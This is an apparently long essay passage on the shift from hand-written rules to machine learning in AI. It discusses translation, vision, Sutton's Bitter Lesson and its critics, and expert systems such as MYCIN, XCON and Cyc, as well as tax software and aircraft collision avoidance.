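Suppose the data contains only "le chien / the dog" and "le chat / the cat". At first the program divides the credit for "chien" equally between "the" and "dog". But "the" appears in both pairs, so the program estimates that "the" becomes "chien" a quarter of the time, while "dog" becomes "chien" half of the time. On its next pass, it gives "dog" two thirds of the credit for "chien". Further passes push this share towards 100%.

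DARPA tested Candide against Systran. Judges scored the translations from 0 to 1 for fluency (how natural the English was) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning survived).

| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran (rules) | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide (learned) | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

Candide produced better English, but the rule-based Systran kept more of the meaning, so it would have been the better choice for someone who needed to understand a French document. Still, in a few years, people who didn't know French had built a system that came close to a product with more than twenty years of development.

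Google's translation service used Systran for most languages until 2007, when Google replaced it with its own statistical system, which learned translations of phrases from documents that exist in two languages. In 2016 Google began moving to a neural network that reads a whole sentence before translating it. Google reported that this cut errors by 60% on average, meaning that the network closed 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. From English to Spanish, the phrase-based system scored 4.885 out of 6, the network 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the network closed about 88% of the gap. Systran launched its own neural system in the same year.

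General language models have since overtaken many specialised translation systems. In the 2024 round of WMT, a yearly translation contest, the chatbot model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked at or near the top for most language pairs. In 2026 an ordinary chatbot can produce a usable translation between any two major languages. Hand-written rules still have niche uses, as in Apertium, a free program that uses them to translate between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, where there is less to rearrange. Languages with very little written text remain difficult for all systems, as the Kalamang experiment showed.

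### Vision

Computer vision already used learning before its change in 2012. In the 2000s, researchers usually decided which features of a picture mattered and wrote a procedure to find them, then trained a classifier to recognise objects from those features. One popular procedure, SIFT, finds distinctive spots, such as corners, and describes the directions in which brightness changes around them. This description stays much the same if the object is turned or further away.

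The ImageNet contest gave programs about 1.2 million labelled training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and made an error if none was right.

| Year | Entry | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner, deep neural network | 15.3% |
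| 2015 | Winner, deeper neural network | 3.6% |

A person who practised on the categories made about 5% errors.

The 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet, came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. It had about 60 million weights and learned its features and its classifier together from raw pixels. A computer vision researcher interviewed for *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) recalled that when the result was announced, senior people in the field objected that such a network could not cope if an object moved within the picture. Yann LeCun, who had built similar networks in the 1980s, answered them. When somebody asked him whether these models were fundamentally different from the old ones, he said they were exactly the same.

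AlexNet still relied on one piece of hand-written knowledge. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. In 2020 Google researchers removed most of this built-in knowledge by cutting each picture into square patches and giving these to a type of network designed for text. The network did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet, but as well or better when first trained on 300 million pictures. This suggests that the built-in knowledge helped when there was less data, but that enough data could replace it.

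In 2026 vision systems learn almost everything they use from data. Engineers still write some geometry by hand, for example to work out distances from two cameras, because the equations are known and exact.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a general conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision. His argument begins with the falling cost of computation. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold over twenty years. Researchers plan one project at a time, so they treat computing power as fixed and rely on their own knowledge of the problem to make improvements.

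Building human knowledge into a program "always helps in the short term", Sutton grants, but then progress levels off. Researchers who are writing in knowledge have less time to work on methods that use more computation, and the knowledge complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Eventually somebody else makes the breakthrough with a simpler, more general method. Sutton advises researchers to build in only methods for discovering things about the world, rather than what we have already discovered, because the world is endlessly complicated.

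Sutton names two methods that keep improving as computation grows, search and learning. A search program can be entirely hand-written, as the one that solved checkers was. So Sutton is arguing against building in knowledge of a particular subject. Even if he is entirely right, it does not follow that a machine has to learn.

The 1970s speech contest was better evidence for search than for learning. Sutton describes it as a win for statistical methods over methods that relied on human knowledge, but the winning system, Harpy, used a hand-written grammar. Like the statistical systems, Harpy ran a single large search, an approach it had partly taken from one of them.

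Nielsen, who pointed out how much chess knowledge went into Deep Blue, also objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. A prediction with no date is little help to someone choosing a method now. Nielsen adds that Sutton leaves out most of what computers do. Pocket calculators don't use trained networks, and better algorithms from human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster machines have. Excluding such problems from AI would make Sutton right by definition, because AI would then mean whatever written methods are bad at.

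Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems closer to the truth than Sutton's version. A physicist can write down exactly which symmetries a system of particles obeys, and a network with those symmetries built in needs far less data. But speech, translation and vision all depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Nobody can write down what makes a sentence sound natural, for example, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck was always going to be severe in these fields.

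Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, a reply from the same month, argues that people's work has moved to designing the network, choosing how to train it and labelling the examples. His main example is convolution, but he also mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. Brooks thinks that adding enough labelled pictures to teach a network this builds in knowledge just as much as writing it in directly.

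The picture-patch network did well without convolution, which weakens his point about it. His point about labels describes ImageNet well, since thousands of online workers sorted its 14 million pictures into categories from a hand-made dictionary. But labelling a rhinoceros, which almost anyone can do, is different from explaining how to recognise one, and the people who tried to explain it lost the contest.

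Brooks also asks for an account of total cost, including electricity, and this concern is still valid. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) notes in its report on the future of AI research that scale and cost keep universities from developing the leading models. High cost makes learning less worthwhile for many jobs, but it doesn't show that rules would do those jobs.

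The most serious weakness in Sutton's essay is its choice of cases. Writing in 2019, he chose fields where computation had already succeeded. A fair test would list the problems AI researchers were working on in, say, 1980, and count how each turned out. The cases also overlap. IBM's speech researchers started statistical translation, Hinton's group worked on both speech and vision, and all three fields later used the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

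Events since 2019 are a better test, because Sutton could not have picked them. The picture-patch network and the general language models that now translate both fit the lesson. So does NetHack, where hand-written programs won a contest in 2021 and a language model won the game itself in 2026. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did not fit at first, because its builders put in a lot of knowledge about molecular geometry. Its 2024 successor dropped much of that geometry and could predict more kinds of molecule. But Stockfish's developers still write its search by hand, and rules still do well in simulated driving. Overall, the record favours Sutton, with the limits Rezende described.

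### Why opinion changed when it did

Error rates explain much of the move from rules to data, but not its timing. Researchers had most of the components of AlexNet by 1989, and most of the field ignored them for another two decades.

Part of the explanation goes back to the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built around 1960 with 400 light sensors and weights adjusted by electric motors. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that simple versions could not compute some easy functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, where each *x* is 0 or 1. It must switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂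 > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third switches on when the first unit is on and the second is off. But no method for training such layers was widely known in 1969.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that Minsky and Papert's proofs did not by themselves show that researchers had to abandon neural networks. People read them that way because it helped to justify symbolic AI, which was becoming an institution with its own funds and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history. Cardon and colleagues report that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that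 DARPA and the US Air Force spent on AI research between 1964 and 1974. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?* (reprinted on the Daily Papert website). In it, a jealous "artificial sister" wants Lord DARPA's money for herself and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister.

Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because neural networks also lost favour to other kinds of learning. One researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered that papers on neural networks were almost impossible to publish until about 2010. Many researchers preferred support-vector machines, a learning method that, unlike neural networks, was mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution for the training data. In 2007, after a major conference rejected their papers, LeCun's group drove participants to a nearby hotel for an unofficial session, where LeCun argued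 that a theory that ruled out what worked was the wrong theory. On this account, large collections of real-world data settled the dispute, because neural networks made better predictions on them.

Cardon and colleagues also counted publications. In their count, symbolic AI led neural networks from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. But their search terms for the two fields leave out hidden Markov models and support-vector machines, so the count excludes the statistical methods that displaced rules in speech and translation. This makes the change look more like a two-way contest between symbolic AI and neural networks than it was.

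Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that ideas often win because they suit the available machines. Lisp and Prolog, the standard programming languages of AI, suited logical rules, and so did much of the specialised hardware of the 1980s. Training a neural network, by contrast, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors were slow at this because they worked through instructions in sequence and fetched data through a narrow channel. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

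If this is right, the available hardware favoured symbolic AI for thirty years and has favoured neural networks since. Today's results would then not show what rules could do with comparable investment. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that the dominant approach also influences which chips manufacturers design. It recommends that researchers develop methods for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available.

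Hardware explains why neural networks had to wait much better than it explains why rules lost. Statistical systems running on ordinary computers overtook rules in speech, and challenged them in translation, years before anyone trained neural networks on graphics chips. Faster chips would not have helped linguists work out which rules to write. Hooker lists the Connection Machine among machines that favoured logical languages, yet it was the computer on which learning from past cases overtook the census expert system.

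In Li's explanation, as Green summarises it, IBM wanted to create demand for more powerful computers, and a method that needed a lot of computation suited that aim. IBM's group adopted methods that needed large amounts of data in the 1970s, when computer-readable text was still scarce, and then had to find the data. This reverses the usual account, in which abundant data made the methods attractive.

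Li also stresses the Common Task Method, which DARPA's programmes spread through language research from the late 1980s. Participants get the same data, and an organiser scores their systems on the same hidden test. Li argues that statistical systems won partly because they were the kind "that could be tested most effectively". A shared score let funders see progress and let newcomers with no linguistic training compete, but it also shaped what counted as progress.

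Translation researchers probably underrated rule-based systems for some years because of how they measured quality. From 2002 most of them used a score called BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. A rule-based system therefore scores poorly if it expresses the same meaning in other words. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found that human judges rated Systran, a rule-based system, above statistical systems that had beaten it on BLEU. This bias cannot explain the later success of neural translation, which human judges also rated higher.

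### Marcus, LeCun and Bengio

The success of learning from data changed the argument. By the late 2010s, few people in the public debate thought rules alone would suffice. They argued instead about whether learning alone would, and in particular about symbol manipulation, which means performing step-by-step operations on symbols according to strict rules, as in algebra.

The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond cases like their training data. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), he argues for hybrid systems that join learned networks to symbol manipulation. He accepts that a machine might learn to manipulate symbols, but thinks that something must be built in first, since "without some innately given learning device, there could be no learning at all". A little built-in structure also makes learning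 much more efficient, and Marcus's favourite example is the convolutional network, which LeCun invented.

Marcus was replying to *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, in which Browning and LeCun agree that a human-like machine needs to manipulate symbols but deny that people have to build in a separate module for it. They argue that humans invented symbols late, mainly to cooperate, and learn to use them as they learn other skills, so a network can learn to use them too. In their view, a hand-written module would force all reasoning through a narrow channel and prevent the network from finding solutions that programmers would not think of. They also do not think that making networks larger is enough.

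Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, debated Marcus in Montreal in December 2019. Marcus reports that Bengio explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. Bengio was then trying to extend neural networks from fast, intuitive judgements to slow, deliberate reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "System 1" and "System 2". He wanted to design networks that attend to a few concepts at a time, with everything still learned. Marcus thinks this looks like symbols under another name. Bengio would say the difference matters because the network would learn its own concepts instead of receiving them from a programmer.

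Goel, an outside observer, complained that each camp attacks a caricature of the other and that many of the arguments, including the calls for a third way, repeat those of the 1980s. Marcus and LeCun do seem to agree on more than their tone suggests. Both want some built-in structure and accept that symbol manipulation can be learned, but they disagree about how much to build in.

Since then the evidence has moved towards LeCun on that point. In 2022 Marcus cited a leading model's trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. Current models solve such problems by writing out the steps or running a short program, and GPT-6 Astra wrote logical rules for games that were new to it. Nobody installed a module of the sort Marcus described, although these models rely on ordinary, hand-written software to run their programs. Marcus could still call them hybrids, since he argued in the same essay that "a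 learned hybrid is still a hybrid". By that definition, he may have been right that the machines would be hybrids but wrong that people would have to build the symbolic part.

### What researchers think

The AAAI report also includes a survey of 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55%, or roughly 260 people, chose reasoning.

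In one question, respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and 38.2% said 25% or less. These add up to 100%, so nobody answered between 25% and 50%, probably because the options came in steps. If so, someone whose real estimate was 40% would have had to round it up or down.

It is also unclear what the percentage measures. A language model that writes a program and runs it might be 1% symbolic by lines of code but 90% by the source of its answer. Symbolic rules can also be learned, so a respondent who expected machines to learn all their rules could still have answered 100%. On another question, only 23.7% of respondents said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

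On a second question, which got more attention, 76% of the survey's respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in all areas. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed this to language models, although the question covered every current approach. Respondents in that 76% could still expect a new learning method, with no hand-written rules, to succeed.

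The respondents were volunteers from one professional society with a long tradition of symbolic research, so they may not represent the field. AAAI published the results in March 2025, before most of the progress on unfamiliar puzzles and games. The survey is good evidence that many academic researchers then expected symbols to matter, but only weak evidence about whether people will have to write them by hand.

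## Hand-built systems in service: expert systems, Cyc and commercial software

Many organisations have chosen to buy software built on hand-written rules. Expert systems, which were called AI, brought such rules into medicine and industry. MYCIN is the best documented of these systems.

### MYCIN

A Stanford team developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, often before a laboratory had identified the bacteria. It grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one of them in full. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and lives without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it belongs to a group called bacteroides.

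The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The facts have certainty factors too. If a doctor is sure about the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the oxygen, MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.8, and multiplies it by 0.6, which gives bacteroides a certainty factor of 0.48.

MYCIN starts from what it needs to conclude and works backwards. In one of van Melle's examples, it is trying to find out which organisms need treatment:

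1. One rule concludes that an organism needs treatment if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is causing significant disease. MYCIN has the first two facts, so it looks for rules about significant disease.
2. A second rule gives strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease if the sample came from a normally sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant. The sample is blood, which is sterile, so MYCIN looks for rules about contaminants.
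3. A third rule gives weak evidence (0.4) of a contaminant if the sample is blood, the organism is gram-positive and somebody added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin. No rule can work out whether anybody did, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

If a doctor types "WHY" instead of answering a question, MYCIN shows the third rule, and if the doctor types it again, MYCIN shows the second. MYCIN also skips any rule with a condition it has already found to be false, so for this gram-positive organism it would never ask a question to test the bacteroides rule.

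According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, experts approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice in each of the team's first two evaluations, but the results were hard to interpret because the experts knew they were judging a computer and nobody knew how much of a specialist's advice they would have approved. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) fixed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They chose ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each, from MYCIN, eight Stanford doctors and students, and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who wrote them or that one prescriber was a program.

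| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Best of five Stanford specialists | 62.5% |
| Treatment the patients actually received | 57.5% |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% |
| Junior doctor | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample. But the test is good evidence that a few hundred written rules could match specialists on this task. MYCIN and the patients' own doctors both covered every treatable infection, but the doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

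The raters disagreed a lot, which helps to explain why nobody scored higher. For one patient, four of the eight wanted penicillin alone, which MYCIN had recommended, and the other four rejected that choice and wanted a second drug.

Even so, MYCIN never went into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that a doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could have taken half an hour or more. Work on the rules stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made them badly out of date.

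The team learned from this. Its next program, ONCOCIN, helped with chemotherapy, and Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in 1981. It replaced a form that doctors had to fill in anyway and took them five to seven minutes. Its rules were also easier to collect, because most came from existing written treatment plans.

### Brittleness

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would be likely to die first of dehydration from diarrhoea. McCarthy assumed that a doctor would notice this and treat the diarrhoea.

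This is brittleness, a program's tendency to work well inside the area its rules cover and fail badly, without warning, just outside it. MYCIN could produce such advice because it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them, as *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out. Its rules linked findings to bacteria and bacteria to drugs, but did not represent the patient's risk of dehydration.

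The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a car-loan program that approved a teenager who claimed to have spent twenty years in the same job. Each answer on the form was acceptable on its own. The programmers had not thought to write a rule comparing the applicant's age with the years in the job, because no human clerk would need one.

The builders can repair either failure in minutes by adding a rule, but they first have to see the failure or think of it. Learned systems are brittle too. For example, a network misread a stop sign with tape on it. Brittleness therefore counts against hand-written rules only if learning reduces it. Learning has reduced it for everyday knowledge of the kind in these two stories, and a current chatbot will say that a cholera patient needs fluids.

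### XCON

XCON, unlike MYCIN, was a commercial success. It checked orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers assemble a computer from thousands of parts. A typical machine had about 90 components, and orders often included parts that would not work together or left out essential ones. Before XCON, technical editors checked every order by hand. According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC had tried three times to automate the job with ordinary programming and failed, partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of those programs affected one another or to change them as knowledge grew.

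John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon delivered the first version of XCON, which had about 750 rules, in 1980. A typical rule specifies what to do next, given the program's current step and the available parts. By 1986 DEC had put more than 50 person-years of work into XCON, and it was configuring over 97% of orders for the VAX-11, DEC's main computer line. Customers paid only once their machines worked, so correct orders brought money in sooner. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the saving at $25 million a year.

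Upkeep was expensive from the start. The DEC engineer Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the company's staff needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. He thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of any expert system. By 1984 XCON had 2,500 rules. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and reported that the program was getting harder to change. By then DEC was rewriting it in a new language to make changes easier.

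Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about a dozen every working day. If each change took one person a day, a dozen people could have kept up, and $25 million would have paid for them many times over. A rule base this size is difficult to maintain because a new rule can interfere with an old one, so the work per change grows with the number of rules.

Bad rules were not the only cause of this. Of the first 2,500 or so rules that DEC added, Bobrow and colleagues attribute about half to refining what XCON already did, 35% to handling new kinds of computer, and 15% to new duties such as planning the layout of cables. DEC kept inventing products, and someone had to write rules for them. A learning system would have had more trouble with new products, because there are no past orders to learn from on the day a product launches, while the engineers who designed it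 already know which parts fit.

XCON improved with experience in a sense, but as with the junk-mail filter, people did the learning and then edited the program. When users reported a mistake, staff worked out whether the fault was in the parts database, the rules or the order itself, and a particular person was responsible for fixing each kind.

### Why most expert systems disappeared

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use. The survey probably missed some systems and overcounted successes, since companies rarely publish papers about programs they have abandoned. A trade newsletter, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), estimated that several hundred larger systems and several thousand small ones were working in the United States, but described its method as "less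 than scientific".

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that most early commercial expert systems fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were thriving. This decline is not clear evidence against hand-written rules, because technical performance and cost were not the main reasons for it. Users did not accept the systems, developers left, companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, or priorities changed.

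A system's abandonment is weak evidence that its rules failed. MYCIN, for example, matched specialists but was never used in practice. Long use is somewhat better evidence that rules work, because a program that does a job for years and saves money must be doing it adequately. But it shows only that rules suffice for that job, at the standard the owner accepts. A company may also keep an old system because replacing it would be expensive or risky, without having compared it with any alternative.

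When the person who understands 2,000 interacting rules leaves, the company faces the knowledge acquisition bottleneck a second time, because it has to recover that knowledge from the rules. This problem deserves more attention than it usually gets. Companies that use trained networks avoid it, but only because nobody understood the networks' weights to begin with.

### Cyc

Lenat thought that writing down common sense would cure brittleness. He began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the company Cycorp took it over in the mid-1990s. Cyc, which he worked on until his death in 2023, is the largest test of hand-written knowledge.

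In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, presented in 1987 and expanded in 1991, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program performs well mainly because of how much it knows. They described three thresholds of knowledge. Below the first, a program does not know enough even to state a problem properly. Past the second, it can solve most ordinary problems in its field, and past the third, extra knowledge is rarely useful. This explains how narrow expert systems could perform well. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that to cope with surprises, a program must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. For example, a medical program that knew that people die without water could have worked out what to do about cholera.

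Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted Cyc to learn, although it is often taken as a bet against learning. Lenat's earlier programs AM and Eurisko made discoveries by themselves for a while and then stopped, and he concluded that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has. The plan was therefore for people to enter knowledge by hand for about a decade, until Cyc had enough to understand text and could learn the rest by reading. Much later it would make discoveries of its own.

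The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in 1991 with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He complained that they jumped from broad slogans about knowledge to a detailed engineering plan without a theory of what knowledge or meaning is. He argued that a representation's meaning depends on its context and on how somebody uses it, and that understanding requires taking part in the world the symbols describe. For example, "the shop is near" may be true for a driver and false for someone on crutches, so the stored sentence alone does not determine whether it is true.

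Cycorp addressed part of this when it gave up trying to keep all of Cyc's statements consistent and divided them into contexts, so that vampires exist only within the story of *Dracula*. But people still had to write the contexts, and Cyc still did not meet Smith's demand for participation, because it interacted with the world only through its users.

A typical use of Cyc's knowledge was searching for photographs by their captions. Asked for a happy person, Cyc could return a picture of a man watching his daughter learn to walk. The caption doesn't mention happiness, but Cyc's knowledge base included statements that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. A person can read this reasoning and check every step, which was rare among AI systems then and still is.

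Yuxi Liu's long 2025 history of Cyc put the project's total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour is two thirds of what Turing estimated it would take to write a program that could hold a conversation. Liu's figures work out at 15,000 assertions per person-year, or about 60 every working day, so most of them must be simple facts and not rules that took an hour's thought. The $200 million is roughly what a leading developer spent on training one large language model in the mid-2020s.

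Cyc produced working applications. The Cleveland Clinic used it to let researchers query its records of heart patients, and Cycorp made a game in which children learn mathematics by teaching a computer character. Cyc never reached the expected point at which it would learn mostly by reading. In 2005 a Cycorp team had Cyc search the web for facts missing from its knowledge base, but people still reviewed what it found.

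Outsiders have struggled to judge the rest. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called the project a catastrophic failure. Liu also judged it a failure and said it should be a bitter lesson.

Eight years after that review, Marcus joined Lenat to defend the approach. Their paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy system needs, including explaining its answers, reasoning about what people believe and withdrawing a conclusion when new facts undermine it. They argued that language models were weak at many of these and that Cyc could do most of them, though it was much worse at handling language than they were. They proposed combining the two, with Cyc checking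 the language model's output and the model suggesting new assertions for Cyc.

The list is sensible, but it contains no head-to-head test, and results on the best public test of common sense favoured learning. In a Winograd schema, a reader has to decide what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed these questions in 2011 as a test that would need knowledge and reasoning. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, and by 2019 a trained network was getting about 90%. Cycorp seems never to have published a score for Cyc on these questions.

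Language models gained common sense by reading, as Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted Cyc to do, but without the decade of hand entry. This refutes the claim that a machine must be given common sense before it can read usefully. It doesn't prove that writing enough knowledge by hand could never have worked, since Cyc might have needed ten times as many assertions or a better design. But after forty years and 2,000 person-years, anyone who thinks the approach could have worked should say how much more would be enough.

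### Finding names in text

Despite the fate of Cyc, businesses did not give up on hand-written rules in the 1990s for entity extraction, the task of finding names of people, companies and similar items in text. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) showed this in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, which classified 177 research papers from 2003 to 2012 and 41 commercial products on sale in 2013.

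| | Rules only | Both | Learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| All commercial products | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Products from large vendors | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The gap in the first column is huge, though the three authors say the column may understate how much researchers relied on rules, since researchers tended to hide them in papers behind phrases such as "entity type constraints". The authors worked at IBM, which sold rule-based products, so they had an interest in the conclusion. The large-vendor group was also small, probably about a dozen products. Neither the authors' interest nor the small sample could produce a difference this large.

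Their explanation is that the two communities judge systems by different criteria. Researchers measure accuracy on a fixed set of labelled text. A company's definition of "product" or "revenue" differs from its competitor's and may soon change. If a customer wants names without titles such as "Dr", the owner of a rule-based system deletes a few rules, while the owner of a learned one has to retrain it. When a rule-based system's output is wrong, an engineer can find the rule responsible. Standard accuracy scores also treat all mistakes alike, but in searching documents for a lawsuit, missing an executive's name is much worse than missing anyone else's.

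Chiticariu and colleagues also complained that researchers ignore the labour in machine learning, such as defining the problem mathematically and labelling far more text than is needed for testing. The census comparison also left out this labour.

Language models have removed much of this case for rules. They need no labelled examples to start, and a customer can tell them in the instructions to leave out titles, or explain in a paragraph what it means by "revenue", without retraining. Flexibility was the strongest argument for rules in 2013, but language models are now often more flexible.

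Rules are still cheaper to run and more predictable than language models. The survey reported speeds on the order of a megabyte of text per second on one processor core. At that rate, one core can process a terabyte in under twelve days, for perhaps $15 of rented computing. The same text is about 250 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and would cost $25,000 to process with a cheap model at 10 cents per million tokens. For a few thousand contracts the difference is trivial, but for a bank screening every message it sends, it may determine which method to use. The usual compromise is to have a model write or check the rules, then use the rules to process the text.

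### Tax returns

The largest body of hand-written knowledge in daily use is ordinary software, which few people call AI. Bobrow and colleagues asked whether a payroll program counts as an expert system, since it contains knowledge of accounting and tax. They reserved the term for programs that keep their knowledge explicit and can use it in more than one way. A conventional payroll program can deduct tax but would have to be rewritten to give advice about it.

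Since tax law is already written down, conventional software should be hard to beat at applying it. In 2025 the American tax software company Column Tax published TaxCalcBench, which gave language models the details of 51 fairly simple households and asked for each one's complete federal return. The best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. The correct answers came from a conventional tax program, so that program was bound to score perfectly, and Column Tax sells such programs. The comparison is still fairer than this suggests, because tax law does have right answers.

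Some of the errors were small. American taxpayers with modest incomes must look up their tax in a printed table, which uses the middle of each $50 band. For 2024, a single person with a taxable income of $50,010 owes the tax on $50,025, which is $6,059. Applying the official percentages to $50,010 gives $6,055. The models often did the second calculation, which is more precise but gives the wrong answer under the tax rules. Nobody could work out the table method from general understanding without being given the instruction.

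These models are more than a year old and worked in text, without a tax program to run. Newer models can write and check such a program, and would surely do much better. But if they do so by writing out the rules, that supports the case for rules in this field, even when a model writes them.

Tax software also shows how hand-written systems avoid their worst weakness, by leaving matters of judgement to the user. The program asks the taxpayer whether a spare room counts as an office. MYCIN asked the doctor whether a patient's defences were weakened, and DXplain depends on physicians to pick out the findings. In each case a person turns a messy situation into an answer that the rules can use, so the rules are not sufficient on their own.

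### Collision avoidance

There is no time for such questions in aircraft collision avoidance. TCAS, which large airliners must carry, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, and its inputs are numbers: distance, height and how fast each is changing. Its basic rule divides the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which they are closing. Two airliners flying towards each other at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so at 8.75 nautical miles they have 35 seconds before they meet. At cruising height, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend at about this point, if their heights are also too close.

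These rules have prevented many collisions, but engineers have had to fix them after accidents. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb and the crew of a cargo jet to descend. An air traffic controller had told the Russian crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS had announced the traffic but gave no order to climb, because its designers had chosen to suppress such orders within about 1,000 feet of the ground.

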